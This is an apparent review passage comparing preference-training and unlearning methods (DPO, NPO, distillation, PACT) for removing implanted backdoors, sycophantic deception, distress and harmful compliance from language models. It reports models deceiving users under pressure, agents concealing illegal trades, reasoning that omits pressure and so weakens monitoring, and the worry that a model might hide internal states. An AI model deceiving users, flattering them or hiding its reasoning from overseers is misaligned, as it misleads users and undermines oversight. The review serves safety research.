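DPO on data that does not target the behaviour may also fail to remove it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers implanted a behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model during pretraining. The behaviour appeared in 16.2 per cent of the model's responses to the trigger before DPO and 16.4 per cent after.

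## Trials on deception and sycophancy in reasoning models

DPO barely reduced the implanted exploits in Qwen and Llama, but it nearly eliminated a more natural kind of deception in two larger reasoning models. Tang and Khanna compared DPO with several other methods on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1). After 500 training steps with DPO, the share of held-out questions on which the model deceived the user fell from 50.4 to 2.5 per cent in R1 and from 66.6 to 5.5 per cent in QwQ. However, both models lost some accuracy elsewhere, and every lower value of β that Tang and Khanna tried severely damaged both.

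### How the trials worked

No one trained the models to deceive in this way. Most of the examples are sycophancy questions like the Concorde one, with a system prompt that tells the model to please a user who suggests a wrong answer. The rest come from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a public relations representative for Purdue Pharma, and a journalist asks whether the company misled doctors about OxyContin. After dropping cases where the answer did not change under pressure, Tang and Khanna had 1,359 examples for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ, and held back 15 per cent for testing.

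Every method trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. Training used one example at a time and a learning rate of 0.0001. For DPO, β was 0.1 and both responses in a pair included the model's reasoning. All but 7 of QwQ's 500 pairs and all but 11 of R1's came from the sycophancy questions, so the results mostly concern flattery the models were instructed to produce and provide little evidence about lying in general.

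The test used 120 questions for R1 and 286 for QwQ. A program flagged answers that asserted the false claim, and the AI model Claude then audited the flags. Claude upheld a flag only if the model did not also assert the claim when asked neutrally, since otherwise the answer was an honest mistake. The program also missed some deception. Claude checked 60 questions on which the original models were not flagged and found that they had given in on 25, so the starting rates are probably too low. No human checked the audit, and each figure comes from a single training run.

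### What replaced the deception

A lower rate of deception does not mean the model is now truthful. Claude also judged each model's answers to 40 sycophancy questions, one answer per question, using the same questions before and after training.

| Answer under pressure | R1, before | R1, after DPO | QwQ, before | QwQ, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 21 | 11 | 34 |
| The user's false claim | 11 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
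| Something else | 11 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| No answer | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In QwQ, correct answers replaced nearly all the false ones. R1 made the user's false claim ten times less often but gave only three more correct answers, and six of its responses contained no answer. Responses usually lack an answer because the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, which happened in 12 per cent of R1's samples after DPO. Forty questions is a small sample, but neither the DPO loss nor the deception rate can reveal this sort of displacement.

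DPO also made both models less accurate even when prompts applied no pressure. R1's score on MMLU fell by 5.7 points, from 85.0 to 79.3 per cent, and QwQ's accuracy on neutral versions of the test questions fell by 6.7 points, from 71.7 to 65.0 per cent. Both drops are larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.002 and 0.007). QwQ also lost 4.6 points on GSM8K, but that may be noise, since two runs of QwQ without DPO on different hardware setups differed by 5.4 points.

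The starting odds probably explain much of the contrast with the implanted exploits. Under Tang and Khanna's three-sample rule, QwQ's failure rate of 66.6 per cent would mean that about 31 per cent of its individual answers were deceptive if the answers were independent, or 66.6 per cent if the three answers always agreed. In both cases, the odds of deception before DPO were within about 1 nat of even, whereas the exploit models favoured the cued answer by around 9 nats or more, so DPO had to shift the odds far less to remove deception.

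### Removal scored against retention

Tang and Khanna combine their measurements into a forget score and a retain score, both between 0 and 1. The forget score is the harmonic mean of the share of the original model's deception that was removed and the share of its accuracy lost under pressure that was restored. DPO on QwQ removed 92 per cent of the deception and restored 58 per cent of the lost accuracy, giving a forget score of 0.71. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a model cannot score well by refusing to answer.

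The retain score measures how much of each of seven abilities the model keeps, and is the harmonic mean of those seven shares. The abilities are neutral accuracy, performance on GSM8K, performance on MMLU, obeying harmless system prompts, following instructions in the user's message (measured by IFEval), keeping secrets, and mentioning the user in its reasoning under pressure. The combined score is the product of the two.

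| Method | Deception, R1 / QwQ | Forget score, R1 / QwQ | Retain score, R1 / QwQ | Combined score, R1 / QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4% / 66.6% | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| NPO | 25.0% / 2.5% | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.32 / 0.42 |
| DPO | 2.5% / 5.5% | 0.79 / 0.71 | ≤0.29 / ≤0.82 | ≤0.23 / ≤0.58 |
| SSPU | 29.0% / 87.1% | 0.31 / 0 | ≤0.92 / ≤1.00 | ≤0.28 / 0 |
| R²MU | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | ≤0.81 / ≤0.26 | 0 / 0 |
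| Distillation | 2.5% / 0.7% | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| PACT | 2.5% / 1.0% | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.94 |

SSPU and R²MU change the model's internal activations on the deceptive examples instead of training on its output probabilities. They did worst, as R²MU reduced deception to zero by making both models incoherent and SSPU made QwQ more deceptive. Distillation uses SFT to train the model to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as it gives under neutral conditions. PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training) is Tang and Khanna's own variant of distillation.

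After NPO training, R1 still answered a quarter of the test questions deceptively. In QwQ, NPO lowered the rate to 2.5 per cent, but 20 of the 25 flagged answers that Claude audited dropped only the false claim and kept the flattering tone. One told the user that their intuition was "so close" to the truth. This result is predictable because NPO's loss doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted answer.

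The forget scores for NPO and DPO are probably too low on QwQ. The program that measures accuracy gives no credit when an answer names the user's guess in order to correct it, and it put DPO's accuracy under pressure at 42 per cent. Claude judged 34 of 40 DPO answers correct, compared with 35 for distillation. On R1, distillation's lead is more convincing, with 29 correct answers against DPO's 21.

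Adding an instruction never to affirm a false claim, a much simpler method than DPO, reduced deception in QwQ to 7.6 per cent, only about 2 points worse than DPO. In R1 the same instruction left deception at 18.3 per cent, and DPO reduced it far more.

### What happened at lower values of β

The responses, including reasoning, ran to about 500 tokens, so a β of 0.1 on summed log-probabilities is equivalent to a β of about 50 on the per-token average. Tang and Khanna estimate that updates at this setting saturate once log-probabilities have changed by an average of 0.16 nats per token. If that change were spread evenly, each token of the deceptive response would keep 85 per cent of its original probability.

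NPO reached this point within 50 steps. Its loss fell from 13.9 to below 0.0005 by step 50 and was below that level at every later recorded step. For the remaining 450 steps, almost all of the training came from the retain term, which used honest answers to neutral questions. The usual remedy for early saturation is a lower β, so Tang and Khanna repeated the runs with the log-ratios averaged over tokens and β set to 16, 4 and 1.

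| β per token | Equivalent summed β | NPO: accuracy under pressure, R1 / QwQ | DPO: MMLU, R1 / QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.1 | 19.2% / 22.4% | 79.3% / 82.3% |
| 16 | 0.03 | 27.5% / 41.6% | 15.3% / 12.7% |
| 4 | 0.008 | 5.0% / 54.2% | 8.3% / 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0% / 1.7% | not tested |

DPO made both models unusable at every per-token setting. Even at a setting of 16, they scored well below 25 per cent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. At a setting of 1, neither model answered any of the test questions correctly, with or without pressure, and the margin reached 12 to 33 nats per token. That is at least 6,000 nats over 500 tokens, whereas even an exploit that is hard to remove might require only 14.

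A summed β of 0.03 is well within the range developers normally use, so this result is alarming. But the learning rate stayed at 0.0001 throughout the sweep. With AdamW, a lower β mainly delays the point at which updates shrink, so saturation may have been all that limited these runs. DPO was also run without the retain term used in NPO, whose models still answered neutral questions at every setting. The sweep therefore shows that this DPO recipe had almost no room for adjustment. A lower learning rate or a retain set might have created some, but Tang and Khanna did not try either with DPO.

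NPO worked well at only one setting, and on only one of the models. At a per-token β of 4, QwQ gave coherent answers, and only 1 of its 16 flagged answers was really deceptive. At the same setting, R1 wrote fluent text about correcting its earlier corrections and never reached an answer. Its deception rate was 1.7 per cent, and a filter for gibberish would not have caught its output. The failure was visible in its accuracy under pressure, which was 5 per cent.

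### Context blindness

Distillation removed nearly all the deception and left GSM8K and MMLU scores intact, but the distilled models largely stopped taking account of their system prompts. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, and none of those three measures detected it.

One test used 30 prompts that give the model a role and a secret to keep, such as plans for a surprise party. The original R1 kept 28 of the secrets and the original QwQ 27, but after distillation each kept 2. The distilled models usually dropped the role, replied as an outside assistant and listed the secret among the possibilities. Obedience to harmless formatting instructions in the system prompt fell from 82.4 to 54.8 per cent in R1 and from 94.2 to 74.8 per cent in QwQ. QwQ's obedience to an instruction to avoid commas fell from 100 to 20 per cent. GSM8K and MMLU questions come without a system prompt, so those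 benchmarks could not detect these changes.

The damage comes from the training target. The model wrote its honest answer in response to the bare question, so the reasoning never mentions the instruction to please or the user's guess. Training the model to produce this text when the prompt does include them teaches it to reason as if they weren't there. An instruction to keep a secret also comes through the system prompt, and the model learns to disregard that too.

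DPO's preferred response is the same text, so there is good reason to expect the same problem. The problem may be worse with DPO, because the rejected reasoning often discusses how to keep the user happy, and the model can easily widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses by avoiding that subject. The share of R1's reasoning traces that mentioned the user fell to 5 per cent of its original level after DPO, compared with 16 per cent after distillation. In QwQ, it fell to 43 per cent after DPO and 34 per cent after distillation.

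Tang and Khanna did not test DPO on secrets, system-prompt instructions or IFEval. They count each missing measurement as a fully preserved ability, so DPO's retain scores are upper bounds, and the true values could be much lower. If QwQ had kept as few secrets after DPO as after distillation, its retain score would be about a third instead of 0.82. R1's score of 0.29, however, depends almost entirely on how often its reasoning mentions the user. Without that measure, the upper bound would be 0.96. Anyone who cares only about the final answers could reasonably consider DPO's known damage to R1 modest, but the missing tests are the ones most likely to reveal context blindness.

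Reasoning that leaves out the pressure is a safety concern in itself, because developers read a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in much the same way as the distilled models. On questions where a misleading cue still changed the answer, both models had become less likely to mention the cue. Imran and colleagues avoided most of this by using GRPO to match only how often the model gives the cued answer, without constraining the reasoning. No such test exists for DPO on R1 or QwQ.

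### Targets that acknowledge the pressure

PACT's only change to the distillation target is a short passage added to the start of the honest reasoning, in which the model writes that the system prompt tells it to agree but that it will work out the answer on its merits. PACT also trains on a retain set of 390 harmless system-prompt tasks, with the original model's responses as targets. These tasks include formatting rules, personas and secrets, and none of them are used in the tests.

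| Method | Secrets kept of 30, R1 / QwQ | System-prompt instructions obeyed, R1 / QwQ | Traces mentioning the user, R1 / QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 2 / 2 | 54.8% / 74.8% | 14% / 34% |
| With the added passage only | 6 / 9 | 48.0% / 84.2% | 99% / 100% |
| With the retain set only | 24 / 26 | 82.8% / 94.4% | 15% / 40% |
| PACT (both) | 25 / 28 | 81.4% / 93.6% | 98% / 99% |

The retain set accounted for most of the effect on secrets and instructions, and the added passage restored mentions of the user. The second effect is partly built in, because the measure checks for the word "user" in the reasoning and the passage used for the sycophancy examples contains it. The trials did not test whether a monitor could detect the pressure as easily as in the original model. Tang and Khanna point out that PACT would still lead the fully measured methods without this component.

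The combined scores are not an even comparison of PACT and DPO, because DPO had neither the retain set nor the improved target, although it could use both. The retain set alone raised the distilled QwQ from 2 secrets to 26, so it might well help a DPO model too. PACT's lead shows that better targets and retain data help, but not whether SFT is a better loss than DPO when both have them.

PACT also reduced R1's agreement with correct suggestions from the user, from 88.9 to 52.8 per cent. The drop was largest on questions the trained model could not answer unaided, where agreement fell from 81 to 25 per cent. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy, since a model that cannot answer a question cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The original R1 had also accepted false suggestions on 45 per cent of those questions, and PACT cut that to 2 per cent.

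In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four ways of training a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. On questions the model could not otherwise answer, training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of incorrect ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that less sycophantic models also tend to revise their answers less when given good information. None of these comparisons included DPO on R1 or QwQ, so a developer should test correct suggestions as well as false ones before concluding that a DPO model has become more honest.

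### A trial in which DPO barely changed sycophancy

In a later study, *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking of DPO and NPO. They tested two smaller models that do not reason at length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their test, a user gives a short biography and then asks a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. A typical user is a conservative, churchgoing business owner from Texas who asks about religion in government. They measured sycophancy as the share of answers that match the user's views.

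To collect examples, Ling and colleagues told each model to be sycophantic and recorded its responses to 400 prompts. They then removed the instruction and used NPO-style losses to make those responses less likely. Many of the responses open with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right!", and the early tokens dominated the updates. A model can lower the loss by dropping the phrase while still agreeing with the user. Their variant of SimNPO, p-NPO, therefore reduces the weight of the first token to 0.05 and the weight of each of the next 14 tokens to 0.1.

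| Method | Llama: language research / politics / philosophy | Qwen: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% / 77.7% / 94.8% | 96.2% / 79.5% / 97.1% |
| SFT | 82.6% / 65.9% / 77.4% | 86.1% / 74.8% / 93.5% |
| DPO | 98.4% / 78.4% / 94.7% | 96.0% / 79.5% / 97.1% |
| NPO | 64.4% / 62.3% / 64.0% | 89.3% / 80.4% / 95.8% |
| SimNPO | 50.9% / 54.8% / 43.6% | 74.0% / 75.6% / 87.9% |
| p-NPO | 50.4% / 53.4% / 43.2% | 72.8% / 76.0% / 83.7% |

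Random answers would match the user's views 50 per cent of the time in the first two subjects and 36 per cent in philosophy, which was not in the training data. Compared with these rates, p-NPO removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and a modest share in Qwen, with almost no loss on MMLU or GSM8K. Most of the improvement over NPO came from switching to SimNPO, since the position weights lowered the average by only 0.8 points in Llama and 1.7 in Qwen.

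DPO had almost no effect in Ling and colleagues' study, but they did very little training with it. They trained on 400 pairs for one epoch. If the four processors divided the data between them, each batch held 64 pairs and the model received about six updates. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate for SFT, and β was 0.5. Tang and Khanna's DPO runs took 500 updates at 200 times that learning rate, although they trained adapters, which usually need a higher rate than full training. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence about what DPO can do, and neither study tested a range of learning rates.

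The training data also differed. GPT-4o wrote both responses in the DPO pairs, while the unlearning methods used the model's own responses. SPIN, which used the same β and learning rate as DPO but took its rejected responses from the model, lowered Qwen's score on politics to 67.8 per cent, the best result on that measure. The unlearning methods also included a retain term, which trained the model on answers it had given when told not to be sycophantic. These answers showed the model what to do instead, which plain NPO does not.

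The large reductions also did not carry over well to factual questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, Llama followed it 41.0 per cent of the time before p-NPO and 38.7 per cent after. Qwen's rate fell from 63.6 to 56.5 per cent. Agreement with correct suggestions barely changed, which is a better result than PACT's, but p-NPO left so much of the original behaviour in place that there was less opportunity for harm. The creativity in the title refers to a side effect of p-NPO. In 88 per cent of comparisons, a small judge model preferred stories by the p-NPO version of Llama to those by the original.

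### How the pairs affect the result

Even with the learning rate tuned, DPO's effect on sycophancy varies greatly between models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs much like Tang and Khanna's. The preferred response came from a bare question, and the rejected one came from a version in which the user favours a wrong answer. They compared DPO with SFT on the preferred responses, choosing the best learning rate for each method. The table shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong answer.

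| Model | Before training | DPO | SFT on own neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 86.0% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

DPO was best on the smallest model and made Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest, considerably worse. A plausible reason is that Gemini already resisted the user's suggestion on most questions, so many of its training pairs would have contained two correct answers. DPO then reduces the probability of one good answer in favour of another, which is how it lowered refusal rates in models that already refused. Irpan and colleagues describe no filter that would have excluded such pairs from the sycophancy data.

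They did filter the pairs for a second task, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests), and kept only cases where the trick had worked. DPO cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8 to 3.5 per cent on one benchmark. It again had an unwanted side effect, as Gemini answered fewer harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. It answered 98.1 per cent of them before training, 63.8 per cent after DPO and 73.1 per cent after SFT. Tang and Khanna's requirement that the answer change under pressure seems to have been important to DPO's success in their trials.

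A poor choice of pairs can also teach a model sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces an increase in sycophancy in the open model OLMo-3-7B to its DPO stage. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of that increase. The researchers conclude that OLMo learned the difference between the two models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses, even though the preferred ones were not openly sycophantic. Taking both responses from one model, as Tang and Khanna did, avoids this.

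The usual training statistics do not show whether DPO has changed a model's behaviour as intended. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to bring the rate at which Qwen3-8B endorses users' actions into line with the rate in human responses. The statistics showed that the model was learning to rank the preference pairs, but its endorsement rate still missed the target on one of the two datasets.

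There is much less evidence on deception by agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), DPO training for honesty lowered the deception rate from 21 to 17 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the change ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12. Tang and Khanna tested some of their trained models in a simulated trading job where the models had inside information. Distillation reduced illegal trades, but none of the methods they tested there made a model that had traded illegally less likely to conceal it.

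## Cases where preference training suppresses the behaviour

DPO nearly eliminated deception in QwQ and R1, and it cut the rate of one implanted exploit in GPT-OSS-20B from 99 to 31 per cent. It has also reduced toxicity, the subject of a trial in the next section. Its most complete success was with a fault that nobody had implanted. When a user repeatedly tells Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, that its answers are wrong, the model often writes as if it were in distress. A short run of DPO on 280 pairs almost eliminated this behaviour.

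### Distress in Gemma

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models a task and then rejected their answers over three to eight turns. Seventy per cent of the responses were to number puzzles with no solution, some with ruder rejections or longer conversations, and the rest were to simple questions and ordinary users' prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the most negative phrase in each response from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high frustration. Gemma reached that level in 35 per cent of responses on average. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families reached it in less than 1 per cent. Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, call the instability a natural failure of character training, which makes it a useful complement to trials on model organisms.

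Gemma generated both responses in each preference pair. To get calm responses, Soligo and colleagues added reassuring sentences to the puzzle prompts, such as "both are wins!", which referred to finding a solution and proving that there is none. Even with this reassurance, 10.5 per cent of responses showed high frustration. They kept only the responses that scored 0 or 1 at every turn, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each response with a frustrated one to the same puzzle at the same turn. They trained a LoRA adapter for one epoch with β at 0.1 and eight pairs per batch, which comes to 35 updates.

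Direct preference optimisation reduced Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent. The training pairs covered only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions, ordinary prompts and hostile users. It also extended to stronger distress than most of the training data contained, as only 33 of the 280 rejected responses scored 5 or more. In open-ended conversations where another model tried to provoke negative emotions, Gemma's scores dropped to about the level of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B. Soligo and colleagues found no loss on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding.

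SFT on calm responses failed to reduce the distress, although it used about eight times as many updates as DPO and twice the learning rate. One version used the calm responses described above. Another used responses in the voice of a teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible, and this version slightly increased the distress.

| | Original Gemma | DPO | SFT, calm responses | SFT, teacher responses |
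|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest frustration score, eight-turn puzzles | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Highest frustration score, ordinary prompts | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Average words per response, puzzles with emotional rejections | 447 | 433 | 836 | 1,074 |

Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer responses gave the SFT models more room for emotional language. The scoring would amplify this, because a single bad phrase determines the score for the whole response. SFT can work on a similar problem with different data. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training a model on 6,000 of its own correct, calmly narrated solutions to school-level word problems, and 1,500 episodes in which it finds and fixes a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points (interval 1.12 to 2.46). The Gemma result is therefore stronger evidence against one SFT recipe, which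 used 650 calm responses to unsolvable puzzles, than against SFT in general.

### Why so little training was enough

Gemma's distress in earlier turns increases its distress in later ones. By the fifth turn of the longer puzzle conversations, about 80 per cent of responses showed high frustration. When Soligo and colleagues replaced the model's earlier responses with a placeholder but kept the rejections, the figure fell to about 14 per cent. A modest shift towards calm in the first few turns would therefore remove much of the cause of distress in later ones. This is an inference from the two results, but it would explain how 35 updates could have such a large effect. Most unwanted behaviours, including a one-letter exploit, have no such feedback loop.

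The trained model did much worse once a conversation had already gone wrong. Soligo and colleagues took extremely frustrated responses, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and let the model continue. After DPO, 38 per cent of the continuations still showed high frustration. This rate was lower than the original Gemma's, but about the same as that of the base model from before Google's instruction training. The tests with repeated rejection also stopped at eight turns. Shah found in *Gemma Gets Help* that the untreated model's frustration keeps climbing over 20 turns of neutral rejection, so longer conversations of this kind would be a harder test.

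### Hiding a state or changing it

Soligo and colleagues worried that DPO might teach Gemma to stop expressing distress without removing the internal state that produces it. They tested this by restricting the adapters to some of the model's 62 layers. Adapters on the last 20 layers barely reduced the distress, while adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as adapters on every layer. If DPO had changed only the model's choice of words, adapters on the last layers might have been enough.

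They also converted the model's internal activations into scores for about 1,200 emotion words. When the original and DPO models processed the same frustrated conversations, scores for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original and 0.5 in the DPO model. This is some evidence of a deeper change, but the scores rely on the kind of vocabulary that DPO had trained the model to avoid, so they could miss an internal state that isn't closely linked to those words.

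The accompanying post, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, warns that "post-hoc emotional suppression is a problematic strategy". It says Gemma probably can't strategically mask its internal states, but a more capable model might learn to hide them while they still influenced its actions, and developers would then lose a warning sign. The post favours post-training that produces a stable model in the first place, and questions whether near-zero emotional expression is the right goal.

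### Correcting the preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri dealt with a fault at its source. It arose when the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with DPO. The model had refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, the SFT version (before DPO) and the DPO version both refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "no more than 50 words" was added to the request, the SFT version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied in 95 per cent of 100 attempts.

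The preference data contained 378,000 pairs. Up to 20 language models had supplied the responses, GPT-4o had graded them, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared directions in the SFT model's internal activations. Write h(y) for the average activation over a response y. They computed

b = average of [ h(DPO model's response) − h(SFT model's response) ]

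over 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and

p = h(preferred response) − h(rejected response)

for every training pair. A pair ranks high if p points in nearly the same direction as b, that is, if it rewards the same change that DPO had produced. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The labels were inconsistent, however. One pair rewarded a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and another rewarded a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme.

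They then repeated the DPO stage, starting from the SFT model and using corrected data, and tested each new model on 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse arithmetic |
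| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in arithmetic |

The first two changes affect only 8 per cent of the data, so they are good evidence that those pairs contributed to the fault. The third is harder to interpret because it would remove about 37 per cent of the pairs if the 20 models supplied responses equally often, and some of the improvement could come from doing less DPO. Different ranking methods also picked out different sets of four models.

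Correcting the data differs from training the behaviour out afterwards because the rerun starts from a model that refuses. That model is also the reference model, so DPO only has to avoid creating the behaviour. If a developer instead applied DPO to the finished model, the reference model would be one that complies. On the competitor prompt, its 95 per cent compliance rate means log-odds of 2.9 nats in favour of complying. DPO might well be able to overcome a gap that small, but the developer would still have to check what replaced the behaviour and whether it came back. Goodfire's comparison does not include this option, so it does not show that correcting the data works better.

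Ranking the pairs took only 12 hours on a high-end processor and cost about $30, but correction also requires the original preference data, the earlier checkpoint and enough computing power to repeat the DPO stage. Most people who download a model do not have these, so further training may be their only choice.

### Fifty updates of negative preference optimisation

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) also intervened before the unwanted behaviour had appeared. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. After training on the documents about Ducky, the model showed neither trait. But when they then trained it to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began urging users to give up friendships. Across three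 characters, the untrained trait appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of responses. It never appeared when the model was trained on the first trait without the documents.

To prevent this, they applied NPO between the two stages. The forget set contained 1,000 examples of the unwanted trait, all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Training used β = 0.1 and 50 updates of 16 examples, less than one pass through the data. They then trained the wanted trait as before.

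| Character | Wanted trait after NPO and later training | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl (prefers owls; prefers acacia trees) | 98% | 0% |
| Quanquer (interested in quantum physics; wants to conquer humanity) | 99% | 0% |
| Ducky (talks like a rubber duck; discourages friendships) | 100% | 0% |

This is a clean result, but it shows prevention rather than removal, because the unwanted trait had a rate of zero when NPO began. The wanted trait was not yet present either, so NPO did not have to preserve it. Hahm and colleagues also knew exactly which trait to target, which is why they describe the result as a proof of principle. The test covered ten questions per trait, with ten responses to each, and the scores do not show what the models said instead of the unwanted answers.

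A zero rate after NPO does not necessarily mean that the link between the two traits has gone, because the 50 updates may have blocked only one way of triggering the unwanted trait. Before NPO, a system prompt asking only for the wanted trait brought out the unwanted one in 45 to 56 per cent of responses. Repeating that test after NPO would show whether the link remained.

### What AI agents chose to try

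In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults, among them sycophancy, deception and power seeking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods, each limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The main training method was SFT in 56 per cent of proposals and preference optimisation (DPO, IPO or the related loss ORPO) in 28 per cent.

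On power seeking, 95 per cent of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. The agents reduced power seeking in Llama-3.2-3B, including in text-adventure games that they had not used to guide the search, so preference training very probably contributed. The training sets were small, averaging 286 examples for methods in the lowest-scoring tenth and 530 for those in the highest-scoring tenth. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better.

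These results do not rank DPO against other methods. Agents working on the same fault shared their results and tended to settle on whatever approach dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A method's popularity therefore partly reflects what the agents had read. Later proposals also used different data and settings from earlier ones, so the switch to preference optimisation is not a controlled comparison.

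Another experiment on sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B did restrict the choice of method. The score is the improvement from training divided by the improvement the untrained model needed to reach a perfect result, combined across several benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT, public datasets only | 6.0% |
| SFT, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT with a KL term tying the model to a frozen copy, any permitted data | 18.7% |
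| Any method | 26.4% |

Plain SFT still failed when there was freedom to construct better data, which is consistent with its failure on Gemma. But the experiment provides no evidence for DPO, because the restricted runs excluded preference methods and the best method overall was a form of distillation, in which the teacher was a copy of the model with its internal activations pushed away from sycophancy.

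The reported methods also reduced instruction following for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These declines passed the capability check, which could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. One of the human researchers whom Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited had avoided using DPO to remove deception, citing Razin and colleagues' finding that refusals fell after training on a small set of pairs.

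### Conditions for success

The next table compares several trials of DPO on four conditions that might explain when it works. The sycophancy row refers to the run in which a larger model rewrote the sycophantic answers.

| Trial | Before and after DPO | Good responses before DPO | Who wrote the pairs | Length of responses | Other differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in Gemma | 35% to 0.3% | Common | The model | Hundreds of words | Wording, working and probably length |
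| Deception in R1 | 50.4% to 2.5% | Common | The model | About 500 tokens | Whether the reasoning discusses the pressure |
| Deception in QwQ | 66.6% to 5.5% | Common | The model | About 500 tokens | The same |
| Implanted sycophancy in Qwen3-8B | Score of 0.467 to 0.166 | Common | A larger model (preferred) and the model (rejected) | About 400 characters | Tone and length |
| Implanted exploits in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B | About 99%, almost unchanged | Very rare | The researchers, from correct and cued answers | Probably one letter | Probably none |

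**How often the model already gives a good response** best separates the successes from the failures. This condition also has the clearest mathematical basis, because it sets the reference gap. In Gemma, cutting the rate of high frustration from 35 to 0.3 per cent takes a shift of about 5 nats in its log-odds, less than the exploit models needed. But the trials also differ in model, task and learning rate, and none varied the starting rate alone. DPO's one success in GPT-OSS-20B may be a counterexample, although the strange loss in that run makes the result hard to trust. The condition remains a well-supported conjecture, which could be tested by implanting the same exploit at several strengths and applying identical DPO to each.

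Yan and colleagues found that pairs built from the model's own outputs gave the best results on mathematics problems at both model sizes, but they measured the quality of answers, not whether training removed a habit. The sycophancy run succeeded with preferred responses from another model, so using the model's own outputs is evidently not essential, though it may still help.

The argument that **long responses** hinder DPO is mostly theoretical. Gemma's calm training responses averaged 380 words, and its ordinary responses to the same puzzles averaged 698. At β = 0.1, a pair saturates after a change of about 50 nats, which would be less than 0.05 nats per word if training spread it evenly. DPO still worked, so long responses do not rule out success. The feedback in Gemma's conversations may have made up for a small change in each response, or training may have concentrated on the emotional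 phrases. A trial that shortened the responses and changed nothing else would help to settle this.

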